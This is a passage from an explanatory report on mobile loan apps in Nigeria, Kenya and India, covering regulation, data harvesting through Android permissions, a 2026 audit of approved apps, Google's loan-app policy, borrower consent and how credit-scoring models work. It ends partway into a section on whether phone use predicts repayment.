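# Loan apps in Nigeria, Kenya and India: automated lending, harassment and the lessons for governing AI

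## What loan apps are and how they spread

A loan app is a phone application that lets people apply for, receive and repay small, short-term, unsecured loans. An unsecured loan is one for which the borrower pledges nothing the lender could seize, such as a house or a motorbike. The loans range from a few dollars to a few hundred and are usually due within weeks, and the money often arrives within minutes. These apps spread through Kenya, Nigeria and India in the second half of the 2010s.

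CGAP, a financial-inclusion group housed at the World Bank, sets out the usual way to tell this credit from older kinds in its short explainer *Instant, Automated, Remote*. Lenders decide within seconds, or at most a day, using preset rules instead of case-by-case judgement, and borrowers don't visit a branch. *Digital Credit in Kenya*, a study by Gubbins and Totolo based largely on a 2017 phone survey, describes how a Kenyan who wanted a bank loan in 2006 had to travel about nine kilometres to the nearest branch, see a loan officer and bring a file of documents. A decade later, Kenyan borrowers still needed 11 days on average to secure a loan, across all loan types.

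### One loan from start to finish

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with a large app lender in Nigeria. The product it describes is typical of app loans.

A borrower finds a loan app through a search, an advertisement or a text message and downloads it, most often from Google's Play Store. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) reports that Android runs on more than four in five smartphones in Africa and in Asia. Google's conditions for listing a loan app therefore strongly affect which ones reach borrowers, though lenders also distribute their apps through their own websites, social media and unofficial download sites. Once installed, the app requests permissions, the Android settings that let an app read a type of data on the phone, such as contacts or call logs. Some apps do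 this at first launch and others after registration.

The borrower then fills in an application. The Nigerian lender required a bank account but no borrowing record. It judged applicants using alternative data, meaning information other than a credit history, such as text messages, call records or phone use. Software turned the data into a credit score, an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. Applicants above the lender's minimum score could choose from three loan offers of different sizes. Those below it got no offer, and the lender could reject an application after a fraud check whatever the score.

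Borrowers receive the money almost at once. TRT World's *Why low-income Nigerians prefer payday lenders over banks* describes a 27-year-old chef who tried the Nigerian app Paylater in August 2017 and had ₦10,000 (about $27) in a bank account within ten minutes. In Kenya the money more often goes to a mobile wallet, an account with a phone company that people use on their phones.

In the trial, the first loan averaged about ₦5,600, or $15. Loans were typically due after 28 days and carried interest of 15 to 22 per cent a month, so an average first-time borrower owed roughly ₦6,400 to ₦6,800 on the due date. Borrowers who repaid qualified for gradually larger loans, and many borrowed again. Over about three months, the average person in the sample borrowed a total of ₦21,300, nearly four times the average first loan.

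A loan can also end in default, which means the borrower fails to repay by the agreed date or within a set number of days after it. About 7 per cent of the loans in the sample ended that way, but because people borrowed repeatedly, 23 per cent of borrowers defaulted at least once. This lender charged no late fee and only refused defaulters further credit. That is a mild response, and a firm that shares its records with academics is probably not typical of the harsher lenders. In India, outside firms that specialise in debt recovery often step in when a payment is late, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021).

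### Who runs the app, and who lends the money

Several businesses are involved in a loan like the one in the Nigerian trial. A lender puts up the money and bears the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. A developer writes the software, an app store distributes it, a payment company transfers the loan and the repayments, and a collector may chase the debt. The payment company can matter a great deal. In Kenya, according to the *Digital Credit Market Inquiry Report* (2021) by the Competition Authority of Kenya and Innovations for Poverty Action, most digital loans settle through mobile money, which closely ties the markets for digital credit and mobile money.

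The term "deployer" is useful for discussing responsibility. It means the business that uses an automated system on people, as distinct from the developer who built it. A lender that buys its loan software from a supplier and uses it on the public is a deployer, even if nobody on its staff could have written the code.

The deployer of a loan app is often easy to identify, but it can be hard in India, where many apps belong to technology firms that connect borrowers with licensed finance companies, as Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*. The Reserve Bank of India described one such arrangement, in which the technology firm promises to cover the finance company's losses up to a set share. The licensed company then holds loans it has taken little part in making, while the firm that finds the borrowers, scores them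 and carries that risk has no licence.

### What software does and what people do

Lenders advertise the whole process as automatic, and much of it is. The division of labour changes along the way, though.

| Stage | Who acts | Work that software does | Work that people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Lender, app store | Shows advertisements, delivers the app | Set the store's rules and plan the marketing |
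| Permissions | Lender, borrower | Reads the data that the borrower has opened to it | Choose which data to request; tap to agree |
| Application | Borrower, lender | Checks identity papers, matches a face to a photograph | Fill in the form |
| Decision | Lender | Computes the score, accepts or refuses, selects the offers | Set the minimum score and the price range |
| Payout | Payment company | Transfers the money | Usually nothing |
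| Due date | Lender, payment company | Sends reminders, tries to debit the borrower's card | Answer queries at a call centre |
| Default | Lender or outside collector | Blocks new loans, sends messages in bulk | Telephone the borrower and sometimes the borrower's contacts |

"Automated" lending can mean very different things. Gubbins and Totolo describe loan decisions in Kenya as a set of rules applied to whatever data the lender has, which need not involve machine learning. Ramesh and colleagues describe Indian apps that use machine learning to model risk and detect fraud, face recognition to verify applicants, and chatbots for customer service. Automation also includes text messages sent on the due date, which require only a simple timer.

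The label "automated" is most misleading for debt collection. CGAP counted collection decisions among those based on preset parameters, but lenders contacted borrowers through messages and call centres. The Reserve Bank of India found recovery agents using borrowers' contacts and photographs to harass them and their families. Software had gathered this data, but the agents decided how to use it. Unlike a complaint about an app wrongly refusing a loan, a complaint about an abusive call to a borrower's employer is at least partly about the conduct of debt collectors, which is a much older problem than automated decisions.

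### Why the markets grew

Loan apps spread after cheap smartphones became common. India had about 100 million smartphones in 2014 and more than 700 million in 2021, according to the Reserve Bank of India. Lenders also needed a way to pay strangers and be repaid without handling cash. Kenya has had one since 2007, when the telecoms company Safaricom launched its mobile money service M-Pesa. India built the Unified Payments Interface, which moves money between bank accounts instantly, and lenders there could confirm an applicant's identity remotely through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Nigerian apps mostly used ordinary bank accounts. About half of Nigerian adults used formal financial services around 2020, and 89 per cent owned a mobile phone, according to survey figures that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

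Loan apps were able to spread because banks had little interest in making small loans to individuals. Gubbins and Totolo report that in 2009 only one in ten Kenyan adults with a mobile phone had ever borrowed from a bank or other formal lender, while half had borrowed from informal sources such as friends, shopkeepers and savings groups. Nigerian banks preferred to lend to businesses and rarely lent without collateral or a guarantor, according to TechCabal's *Unchecked ambition, lax regulations*. Indian banks were also reluctant to lend to small borrowers with little or no credit history.

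Lenders are reluctant to make small loans because vetting a borrower costs about the same whether the loan is large or small. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s loan apps are pulling back from the small loans that built them* (2026) puts the cost of a comprehensive credit-bureau check at ₦1,500. A loan of ₦5,000 at 20 per cent interest earns ₦1,000, so the check would cost more than the interest even if the borrower repaid in full. Chasing an unpaid debt can cost far more. Adedeji Olowe, the head of a loan-software company, remarked that it makes no sense to spend ₦200,000 on a letter and follow-up over a debt of ₦10,000. An app that scores applicants from data already on their phones avoids most of the vetting cost but not the cost of collection, which gives lenders of very small sums a standing reason to look for cheap ways of making people pay.

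Some borrowers turned to loan apps for privacy as well as speed. Ramesh and colleagues interviewed 29 financially stressed users of loan apps in India. Banks had wanted birth certificates, proof of employment and willing guarantors, and had sent loan officers on unannounced visits. Relatives gave unwanted advice along with the money, or refused to lend. One borrower had paid a local moneylender ₹500 in interest on a one-month loan of ₹2,000 and was harassed as well. The apps seemed quicker, and several people valued them because nobody else would know about the loan. Twenty-nine interviews cannot show how common these motives were, but they help explain why the later shaming hurt borrowers. Lenders who called relatives took away the privacy that some of these borrowers had wanted.

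### From the first phone loans to the boom around 2020

Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, Kenya's first digital loan product, in 2012. It worked through mobile money and needed no separate loan app. In its first two years it made over 20 million loans to 2.6 million borrowers. The year before the launch, the bank had 13,000 open loan accounts. Start-ups followed with dedicated loan apps. Tala launched in March 2014, under another name, and Branch in April 2015.

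Loan apps reached Nigeria slightly later. By 2016 Paylater, now called Carbon, had become the first lending app there, and Branch and FairMoney arrived the following year, according to TechCabal's *One-click debt-trap*. Temi Sodipo, a credit risk analyst, told TechCabal that the lender Renmoney threw a party in late 2017 when it had paid out ₦1 billion in loans. By early 2019 it was paying out ₦4 billion in a normal month. Sodipo also recalled newer firms lending to people with bad credit records, and blamed the desperate collection methods on this careless lending. The account is plausible, but Sodipo is on the side of the established lenders.

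The number of Kenyan borrowers is less certain. Central bank data in Context's *'Silicon Savannah' Kenya targets loan apps abusing customer data* show loan app users rising from 200,000 in 2016 to two million in 2019. Household survey figures in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) show 583,263 adults borrowing through apps in 2021 and 668,491 in 2024. The two series probably count different things, so the gap between them is not good evidence that the number of borrowers collapsed.

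Digital lending by a sample of Indian banks and finance companies grew twelvefold between the 2017 and 2020 financial years, to about ₹1.4 trillion. That total includes business and vehicle loans, so loan apps account for only part of it. The pandemic then drove further growth by cutting incomes and keeping people at home with their phones. In the first two months of 2021, the Reserve Bank of India's working group found about 1,100 loan apps available to Indian Android users across some 80 app stores, and judged around 600 of them illegal. Around the same time, more than 120 digital lenders were operating in Kenya and more than 50 in Nigeria.

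### Lenders that take no deposits

Central banks supervise banks closely mainly because banks hold other people's savings. If a bank fails, depositors can lose money and the panic can spread to sound banks. A firm that lends only its investors' money poses no such threat, so a regulator that focuses on risks to the financial system will tend to leave it alone. The Reserve Bank of India said that regulation should match the risk a firm poses to the system and the scale of its operations, and it judged digital lending still too small to endanger financial stability. A lender could treat its customers very badly and still be rated low-risk by that standard.

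Of the three countries, Kenya had the clearest gap in regulation. *Shylocks or Legitimate Lenders?*, an inquiry into Kenyan law, shows that app lenders were not banks, deposit-taking savings cooperatives or deposit-taking microfinance institutions, so neither the Banking Act nor the laws on the other two applied to them. They needed no licence from the central bank. Gubbins and Totolo point out that nobody published data on their loans, and that the legal cap on bank interest rates, in effect from September 2016, did not apply to them. The gap lasted until Parliament passed an amending act in December 2021. However, the central bank already supervised the banks that partnered with Safaricom, and Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, in *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power* (2025), cite estimates that Safaricom and these banks held over 80 per cent of the digital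 loan market.

In Nigeria a lender that took no deposits could operate on a moneylender's licence from a state government, which is easier to obtain than the alternatives, as Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) explains. The licence covered only one state, but once the app was listed, anyone in the country could use it.

India licenses finance companies that take no deposits, but its rules left gaps. A company needed a licence from the Reserve Bank of India only if finance made up more than half of both its assets and its income, and a firm that only ran an app for a lender was not legally a lender. The Reserve Bank admitted that most of the apps had no link to any company it regulated, and that small, lightly supervised finance companies were behind some of the others. Effective deterrence would have required several agencies to act together, but they had no arrangement for doing so.

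All three countries had thin oversight, meaning that either no authority had clear power over loan apps, or the one that did lacked the staff, tools or penalties to use that power. Before 2021, Kenya's central bank had no clear power over the apps. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces a 2019 privacy law that applied to them, but when the commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, was sworn in, she was the office's only employee. She later told Context that the office by then had the budget and independence it needed.

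## What the apps take from a borrower's phone

While governments did little to oversee loan apps, Google, which develops Android and runs the Play Store, set the main limits on what a lender could copy from a borrower's phone. Android controls which data an app can reach, and the store's rules further restrict what a loan app may request. Google has tightened those rules several times since 2019, but in 2025 a large share of officially approved loan apps still requested data that the rules prohibit.

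### How permissions work and what they open

Every Android app contains a manifest, a file in which the developer must declare each permission the app may use. Anyone with a copy of the app can read it. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, by Munyendo, Acar and Aviv, describes three kinds of permission. Install-time permissions give access to less sensitive data, so the phone grants them automatically. Run-time permissions cover sensitive data, such as contacts and messages, and the user has to approve them in a box on the screen. A small class of special permissions covers particular operations that the Android platform defines.

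A borrower who taps "Allow" once for contacts lets the app copy the names and numbers in the phone's address book to the lender's servers, a practice called contact harvesting. The permission prompt controls only whether the app may read the data, not how the lender uses it. The lender's staff can use the contacts to check for fraud and also to find people to call when a payment is late.

Munyendo and colleagues looked up the permissions requested by the eight loan apps most common among the Kenyans they interviewed in 2021. All eight requested access to contacts, text messages, location and storage. Seven requested access to telephone functions, four to the camera and three to the calendar.

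| Data | What a lender can learn from it | Does Google's loan-app policy ban the permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Names and numbers of relatives, friends, colleagues and employers | Yes |
| Call log | Whom the borrower speaks to, how often and for how long | No, though Google's general rules restrict it |
| Text messages | Income, spending and other debts, from payment alerts; also private conversations | No, though Google's general rules restrict it |
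| Photos, videos and files | Family pictures, payslips, identity papers | Yes |
| Precise location | Home, workplace and daily routine | Yes |
| List of installed apps | Rival loan apps, banking apps, betting apps | Yes |

Lenders want much of this data for scoring. Tala's chief executive said that people whose contacts have both a first and a second name are more likely to repay, according to ThisDay's *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (2019). Text messages are especially useful in Kenya, where M-Pesa confirms transactions by text and so leaves a record of them in the borrower's inbox. Coda Story quotes a former marketing director of Branch, who described algorithms that analysed more than 2,000 data points, including M-Pesa messages, call behaviour and handset details.

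Ramesh and colleagues read the privacy policies of several Indian apps, which listed a similar range of credit data: the handset's model and memory, the SIM card and network operator, advertising identifiers, location and "reference contacts". The policies limited the apps to reading financial texts, which come from senders with six-character codes. But the Android permission gives an app access to the whole inbox, so borrowers had to trust lenders not to read the rest.

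### One permission in place of another

A ban on reading contacts does little good if an app can get the same contacts from the call log, which records the number, time and length of each call. An app that sorts those numbers by frequency has a list of the people closest to the borrower. For a debt collector, this may be more useful than the address book, which also holds plumbers and forgotten classmates. Akanji and colleagues point out that the log is also more up to date.

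An audit of approved apps found 26 in Nigeria that broke the national rules while staying within Google's loan-app policy, and 23 of those requested access to the call log. Two of the four such apps in Kenya did the same. The remaining three in Nigeria and two in Kenya requested permission to list the accounts registered on the phone.

Google's policy for loan apps doesn't mention the call log, which Akanji and colleagues describe as permitted, but a separate rule restricts access to it for all apps. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, warned on Google's behalf that the store would remove any app that requested access to text messages or call logs unless its developer had first submitted a declaration form. The current version, in Google's *Preview* (2026) of its permissions policy, reserves the call log for apps that serve as the phone's default dialler or assistant.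 It also forbids developers to reconstruct call-log or message data by other means. Lendsqr, a lending-software company, concluded that the default-app requirement disqualifies most loan apps.

Google's exceptions, however, have allowed apps to read the call log to verify an account by telephone call, and to read messages for "SMS-based money management", while refusing access for "social graph" profiling. The call-verification exception ends on 27 January 2027, according to Google's developer timeline. Google's spyware policy also lists, as an example of a violation, a loan app that sends out a user's "non-financial or personal" messages, wording that seems to allow the collection of financial ones. The 23 Nigerian apps may have held an exception, or Google may have overlooked them. The audit doesn't show which, so it is safer to say that the apps broke Nigerian rules than that they exploited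 a gap in Google's.

### The 2026 audit

The audit is the best evidence on what licensed loan apps can take. Akanji and colleagues gathered apps from five countries whose regulators publish lists of lenders: Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines. The sample, collected in July 2025, included 342 approved apps and about 90 that regulators had struck off or put on a watchlist. (The paper gives the total as 435 in some places and 434 in others.)

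First, the researchers turned legal text into checks that a computer could run. Regulations use phrases like "shall not access contacts", while Android uses technical names for its permissions. Two Android security experts matched the phrases to the permissions by hand, which took several hours per country. The researchers then gave the same task to three language models. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 found every type of data the experts had marked as banned, but Grok 3 missed several. The final lists combined the answers of the first two models, after expert review. The researchers counted only breaches of outright bans as violations, and excluded data that a lender may take with the borrower's consent. Indonesia's rules are based on consent, so this method could not count violations by any Indonesian app.

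In the second step, the researchers inspected the apps without running them. They counted an app as a violator if its manifest declared even one banned permission. They also searched the code for commands that use those permissions, and used the program FlowDroid to trace possible routes from sensitive data to the internet.

Last, they ran the suspect apps on a real phone, an inexpensive older model, with software that logged what each app read and where it sent the data. They opened each app and answered its permission requests but did not register, because that would have required real identity documents, bank details and local phone numbers.

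| Approved apps that | Nigeria | Kenya | All five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke the national rules | 92 of 191 | 13 of 33 | 141 of 342 |
| broke Google's loan-app policy | 69 of 191 | 15 of 33 | 147 of 342 |
| broke both | 66 of 191 | 9 of 33 | 110 of 342 |
| requested anything on the combined list | 145 of 189 | 24 of 32 | 251 of 342 |

(The paper's own country totals vary by an app or two, which makes no difference to the picture.)

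The 251 apps in the last row requested at least one permission on a combined list, which covers everything Google bans for loan apps plus high-risk permissions that at least one national regulator bans. A Nigerian app can therefore be counted for requesting something forbidden only in Pakistan. Adding up the country figures gives 178 approved apps, or 52 per cent, that broke at least one rule applying to them. The other 73 broke no rule in force where they operated. The paper puts that group at 104, apparently because it counts 31 apps that broke only a national rule as compliant. The 178 is the better measure of rule-breaking, though the 251 is a fair measure of how many apps would fail a stricter standard.

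Kenya's national figure is also weaker evidence of rule-breaking than Nigeria's. Nigeria bans all access to contacts, while the Kenyan rule, as the researchers summarise it, concerns access for debt collection. They counted any request for contacts or call logs as a breach, but a request shows only that a lender could break the Kenyan rule, not that it did.

All 317 apps on the combined list, whether approved or struck off, contained code that calls at least one sensitive function. In 166 of them, FlowDroid found a route by which sensitive data could reach the internet. Location data was the most common, with routes in 59 apps, followed by stored files in 46. Only 14 apps had a traceable route for contacts and 12 for text messages. Such tools can report routes that never operate and miss routes in disguised code, so these figures could be too high or too low.

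Of the 166 apps, 148 ran on the test phone, and 37 of those began sending sensitive data as soon as they opened, before anyone had registered or applied for a loan. Most of these, 29, sent location, and two sent the list of installed apps. The six worst sent contacts, messages, details of images and the list of installed apps. The researchers tested only apps that had already looked suspicious, so these results don't show that a quarter of all loan apps behave this way.

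However, the test could not catch an app that collects data only after the borrower registers, applies or misses a payment, which is when a lender has most use for it. The researchers fairly call their results a lower bound. They left out unlicensed apps everywhere, and all apps in India because it had no public list of approved apps when they collected their sample. Of the three countries in this report, the audit therefore covers only Nigeria and Kenya, and only the better-supervised part of each market.

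The researchers sent their findings to Google and the regulators. Google confirmed that it had removed 93 of the flagged apps and was still investigating others. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), the main regulator of loan apps there, acknowledged the findings and said it was working with Google.

### Google's policy for loan apps

Google's early changes dealt mainly with paperwork. One notice, *Upcoming new policies*, required Indian apps that only arranged loans to name every bank and finance company they worked with. Developers in India whose names didn't match the name on their licence had to send further documents.

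On 31 May 2023, Google barred personal loan apps from using six permissions. Legal 500 lists them as storage, images, contacts, location, phone numbers and videos. Android Authority and Finextra reported that the ban also covered call logs, but no call-log permission appears on the list. Google's current policy, *Financial Services*, bans eight permissions. The two additions are writing to storage and reading the full list of installed apps. The policy applies to lenders' apps, apps that find customers for lenders, and loan calculators.

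The same policy forbids loans that fall due in full within 60 days. Google's *Policy updates* (2025) confirmed that only Pakistan has exceptions. The rule would exclude 28-day loans like those in the Nigerian trial described earlier. Lenders must also publish their highest annual rate and a worked example of the cost. In the United States Google refuses personal loans at 36 per cent a year or more, but it sets no ceiling for Nigeria, Kenya or India.

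In all three countries, a lender must now show official approval before it can list an app. Nigerian lenders need a letter from the FCCPC. Kenyan lenders need a licence from the Central Bank of Kenya and must appear in its published directory. For India, Google's *Policy Deadlines* added a requirement on 30 October 2025 that the app itself appear on a government list of approved lending apps. New apps had to comply at once and existing ones by 28 January 2026.

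National rules and Google's policy still don't match. Legal 500 noted in 2023 that India's central bank allowed lenders one-time access to features such as the camera and location to check a new customer's identity, while Google was about to ban access to location and images. Indian rules also forbid access to call logs, which Google's list of banned permissions for loan apps omits. Lenders have to check both sets of rules to stay legal, and those that want more data can look for gaps in either.

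Google said it had also removed more than 2,000 loan apps in India after repeated prompting from the government, Money9 reported. That is nearly twice the number the Reserve Bank of India's working group counted in early 2021. The two counts cover different periods and may define a loan app differently, but the increase is probably also partly due to lenders replacing removed apps. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* describes unregulated Kenyan lenders doing this by changing an app's name to avoid detection.

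### Why review missed what the manifest showed

The 147 approved apps that broke Google's policy had declared the banned permissions in their own manifests. Google already had those manifests and its list of eight banned permissions, so a short program comparing the two could have found the apps.

Akanji and colleagues infer from their results that Google relied heavily on developers' own declarations and on complaints. A loan-app developer fills in a form about the app's financial features and attaches a licence. These documents can show who the lender is and whether a regulator has approved it, but not which permissions the app requests. A lender with a genuine licence can still submit an app that reads the borrower's whole address book. The researchers did not observe Google's reviewers at work, but it is hard to see how so many apps could have passed if anyone had routinely checked their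 manifests.

Another weakness of the form is that the ban covers only loan apps and their close relatives, so a reviewer has to know that an app offers loans before applying it, and the developer is best placed to say so. CyberGuy's *Dangerous malware targets you through fake loan app* describes a 2025 case in which an app called Finance Simplified appeared on the Play Store as a tool for managing money. It offered quick loans and took contacts, messages, call logs, photos and location. Its downloads rose from 50,000 to 100,000 in a week, even though users were already complaining of harassment and blackmail in their reviews.

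Regulators missed the same evidence. Kenya's list includes company names but not app names. None of the public lists records which version of an app the regulator approved, so outsiders can't check whether borrowers are downloading that version. A lender could submit a version that requests few permissions, then add more in an update after approval. Akanji and colleagues recommend that regulators scan apps when granting and renewing licences, and publish a digital fingerprint of each approved version.

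Google has since moved some way towards automatic checks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, from 27 October 2026, Google would check apps for possible problems with contacts or location permissions before review. From the next day, a new policy was to require apps built for Android 17 or later to use a contact picker, which lets the user select individual contacts, unless the developer can justify access to the whole list. That should make it harder for apps to request contacts quietly. But the requirement does not cover apps built for older versions of Android, and full access was already against the rules for loan apps.

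### Apps from outside the store

These store rules do not bind a lender that distributes its app outside the Play Store. The borrower still sees Android's permission requests, but no one at Google has reviewed the app or asked the lender for a licence.

The security company ESET reported clear growth in abusive loan apps from the beginning of 2023, across unofficial stores, websites and Google Play. The growth began before Google's ban that year and included Google Play, so lenders leaving the store because of the ban can't fully explain it.

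Google has begun to extend some control over these other routes. Since 30 September 2026, its developer verification programme has required apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to have a verified developer before people can install them on certified Android phones. Nigeria, Kenya and India were not in that first group. Verification is also narrower than review. It can help the police find whoever published an abusive app, but a verified developer can still request the call log.

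### What consent amounts to

Lenders can reply that the borrower agreed. Tala's founder, Shivani Siroya, argued that customers had no privacy concerns because they willingly granted access. Two interview studies from the early 2020s tested that claim by asking borrowers what they were thinking when they agreed. Both studies are small and describe the market before the main rules took effect, so they are better evidence of why people agree than of how many object.

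Munyendo and colleagues interviewed 20 Kenyan borrowers in July 2021 and went through the permissions of each person's usual app. Half were uncomfortable with the access but would still grant it to get the loan. "When you need money, you won't care about privacy issues," one said. Another feared that refusing would mean no loan. Several learned only during the interview how much the apps could access, and one said they would not use them again.

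Most participants guessed correctly that a lender might use their contacts to chase a late payment, and almost everyone disliked this. Far fewer could say why a lender would want access to storage, and 12 said they didn't know. Five said storage access didn't worry them because they had no idea what it was for. Borrowers in general probably understood less, since 17 of the 20 participants had a university degree and half had a technical background.

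Several of the Indian borrowers whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed saw their data as security for the loan. One compared it with pledging gold or the papers to a house, and said that "digitally we have to pledge all our information". Others saw disclosure as a test of honesty. They felt that a person who meant to repay had nothing to fear, and that holding data back would look like planning to cheat. Many clicked "I agree" without reading the terms, and when things went wrong they tended to blame themselves.

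The comparison with collateral explains a good deal, but it makes lenders look better than they are. A pawnbroker returns the gold when the customer repays, whereas nothing in the permission system makes a lender return or delete a copied address book. One Kenyan interviewee complained of having no way to make the app delete the data. The market price of gold also limits what a pawnbroker can gain from it, while a contact list is valuable to a lender partly because the borrower fears what the lender might do with it.

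A borrower's agreement also means little if refusing ends the loan application. The security company Lookout (2022) found loan apps that would not let users continue if they denied any permission request. Akanji and colleagues saw many apps do the same three years later, even though Google's permissions policy forbids developers to force users into granting access that the app doesn't critically need. Under the policy, developers should also offer users who refuse another way to proceed.

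Borrowers who did read the terms could be misled. Lookout reported that FairKash, an app once on the Play Store in Kenya, promised to use contact lists only to "detect fraudulent loan applications and reduce credit risk". Munyendo and colleagues found that some lenders called borrowers' contacts without disclosing this in their privacy policies. *Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* (2025), a study of financial services built on M-Pesa, still lists poor access to terms and privacy policies as a known problem, though it relies on the Kenyan interviews for this point.

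However clearly an app words its permission request, a borrower can't consent for the people in their address book, who have never heard of the loan. Google's new contacts policy addresses this by forbidding apps to disclose private contact details without the contacts' own permission.

Even if apps were completely banned from reading contacts, lenders could still collect phone numbers through the application form. Ofure, a Nigerian trader whom Zikoko interviewed under a changed name for *Nigeria’s Digital Debt Trap*, entered her teenage son's number as a second contact, hoping to keep the collectors away. They sent him abusive messages. No permission setting could have prevented this, because she had supplied the number herself.

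### Whether lenders need the data

The lenders' best argument is that phone data replaces the records their customers lack. Someone with no payslip, collateral or borrowing history may still have years of mobile money messages, which plausibly help predict whether that person can repay. Branch called the result a "financial identity". Munyendo and colleagues report that Tala claims repayment rates above 90 per cent and credits them to models of its customers' routines, including the places they visit and the people they contact. Without the data, on this argument, lenders would have to refuse these customers or charge all of them more.

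This is a reasonable case for using some phone data, but a much weaker one for copying all of it. For example, if people who save contacts under full names repay more reliably, an app could calculate the share of contacts saved that way on the phone and send the lender only that number. The lender could then score the borrower without holding the contacts' names. A lender that holds the full list can use it for more than scoring. Raheemah Olawuyi, a Nigerian data protection expert, told Zikoko that apps collect contacts as "guarantors" and then use them for intimidation, and that no bank asks for an entire contact list.

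The audit offers a rough test of the argument. Of the 342 approved apps, 91 requested nothing on the combined list of contacts, call logs, messages, stored photos and precise location, including 44 in Nigeria and eight in Kenya. Akanji and colleagues conclude that lending without such access is technically feasible, and 91 working apps are enough to establish that. The scoring industry seems to have expected that lenders could manage without it. Credolab, which sells scoring based on phone data, warned lenders in its guide *Google Play Personal Loans Policy* that Google would reject apps that broke the rules, and offered them "mitigations" for the loss of the banned permissions.

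But the 91 apps don't show that lenders lose nothing. Some may serve salaried people with bank accounts and credit records, or lend mostly to returning customers whose repayments they have already seen. The audit did not examine whom the apps accepted, what they charged or how many borrowers defaulted. A proper test would compare the same lender before and after it gave up a permission, looking at how many first-time applicants without credit records it accepted, what it charged them and how much it lost on their loans. Google's 2023 ban made this comparison possible at every lender that complied, and those lenders hold the figures.

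## How the apps score borrowers and set prices

A lender that knows an applicant only through a phone uses software to score the applicant against past borrowers and decide whether to lend. The price depends partly on how accurate the scores are, because customers who repay have to cover the losses on those who don't. Judging by the available figures, the scores are only moderately good at predicting which first-time borrowers will repay. Lenders can make up for this with high fees, small first loans and aggressive debt collection.

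Software makes many of these lending decisions. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of Kenyan digital lenders, wrote in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that the country's 256 licensed digital credit providers had made 8.37 million loans. He said that models, rather than credit officers, had assessed the applications.

### Building a scoring model

Lenders build a scoring model from records of past loans. Each record shows whether the loan was repaid or defaulted, and what the lender knew about the borrower on the day it approved the loan. Including later data would distort the model, since people may use their phones differently once they have fallen behind. Lenders also choose when a late loan counts as defaulted. If one lender sets the limit at 15 days and another at 90, the first can label a customer a defaulter when the second would not.

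The lender then turns the phone data into features, which are numbers that describe every borrower in the same way. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes how this works in Nairobi. Mwesigwa spent nine months among four start-ups there, and the team interviewed 30 people from lending, data science and policy. One start-up asked a contractor to mark the names, times, amounts and utility payments in 50,000 text messages. The contractor suggested adding food and sports betting. Software can use messages marked like this to calculate a person's income for each past month.

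A team could produce thousands of features this way, but most teams wanted fewer than 20. One developer called boasting about thousands a "PR exercise". Branch's figure of 2,000 data points may therefore reflect what the app collected more than what decided a loan.

A new lender has no past loans to learn from, so it can begin with an expert scorecard, on which experienced staff assign points to characteristics they believe matter. A consultant who had built some early scorecards called this "expert guesswork". The guesses can be badly wrong. One of the start-ups, which the researchers call Moonshot, began with a simple model of how much money had flowed through a person's accounts in six months. A developer recalled that only about 20 per cent of the loans were repaid. The team had assumed that anyone with a large cash flow would easily repay KES 500 (about $4). But small penalties didn't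 bother these people, and many owed five or six lenders and chose whom to pay first.

Once a lender has labels, it can fit a model. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank said that the bank normally used logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

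The x's are the features, and the b's are weights, which software sets to make the actual outcomes of the past loans as likely as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ is −1, that each of the last six months with a regular deposit lowers z by 0.3, and that each other outstanding loan raises it by 0.4. An applicant with five months of regular deposits and one other loan has z = −1 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −2.1, which gives a default probability of about 11 per cent. For an applicant with two such months and three other loans, z is −0.4 and the probability is 40 per cent.

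In this model each extra loan multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5, whoever the applicant is, which is often unrealistic. Three other loans may be a bad sign in someone with irregular income but normal for a trader who buys stock on credit. Tree-based models can pick up such combinations. A decision tree splits borrowers by one yes-or-no question after another, and a random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Forests usually need more data, however, and are harder to explain. Banks get some of the same flexibility from logistic regression by dividing a feature into bands and giving each band its own weight, so that a very large cash flow can count against someone who applies for a tiny loan.

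The model only ranks applicants by risk, so the lender still has to choose a cut-off. Moonshot stopped making a simple yes-or-no decision and varied the loan size instead. If two people could each afford KES 20,000 but one looked less likely to repay, that person would start with a smaller limit and work up to the full amount. Small first loans cap the lender's loss while it finds out how a customer behaves.

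Small loans also help with a gap in the data that researchers call the missing-labels problem. A lender sees repayment only from people it accepted, so if it wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, it never collects the data that would show the mistake. Lending small sums to people near or below the cut-off is a fairly cheap way to find out whether they would repay.

### How well phone use predicts repayment

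*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) uses data from a South American telecoms firm that wanted to move customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which in effect gave each of them about $30 of credit. To learn who would pay, the firm accepted people with good credit records, bad ones and none at all. Of the 7,068 who switched, 11 per cent defaulted, which meant falling more than 15 days behind.

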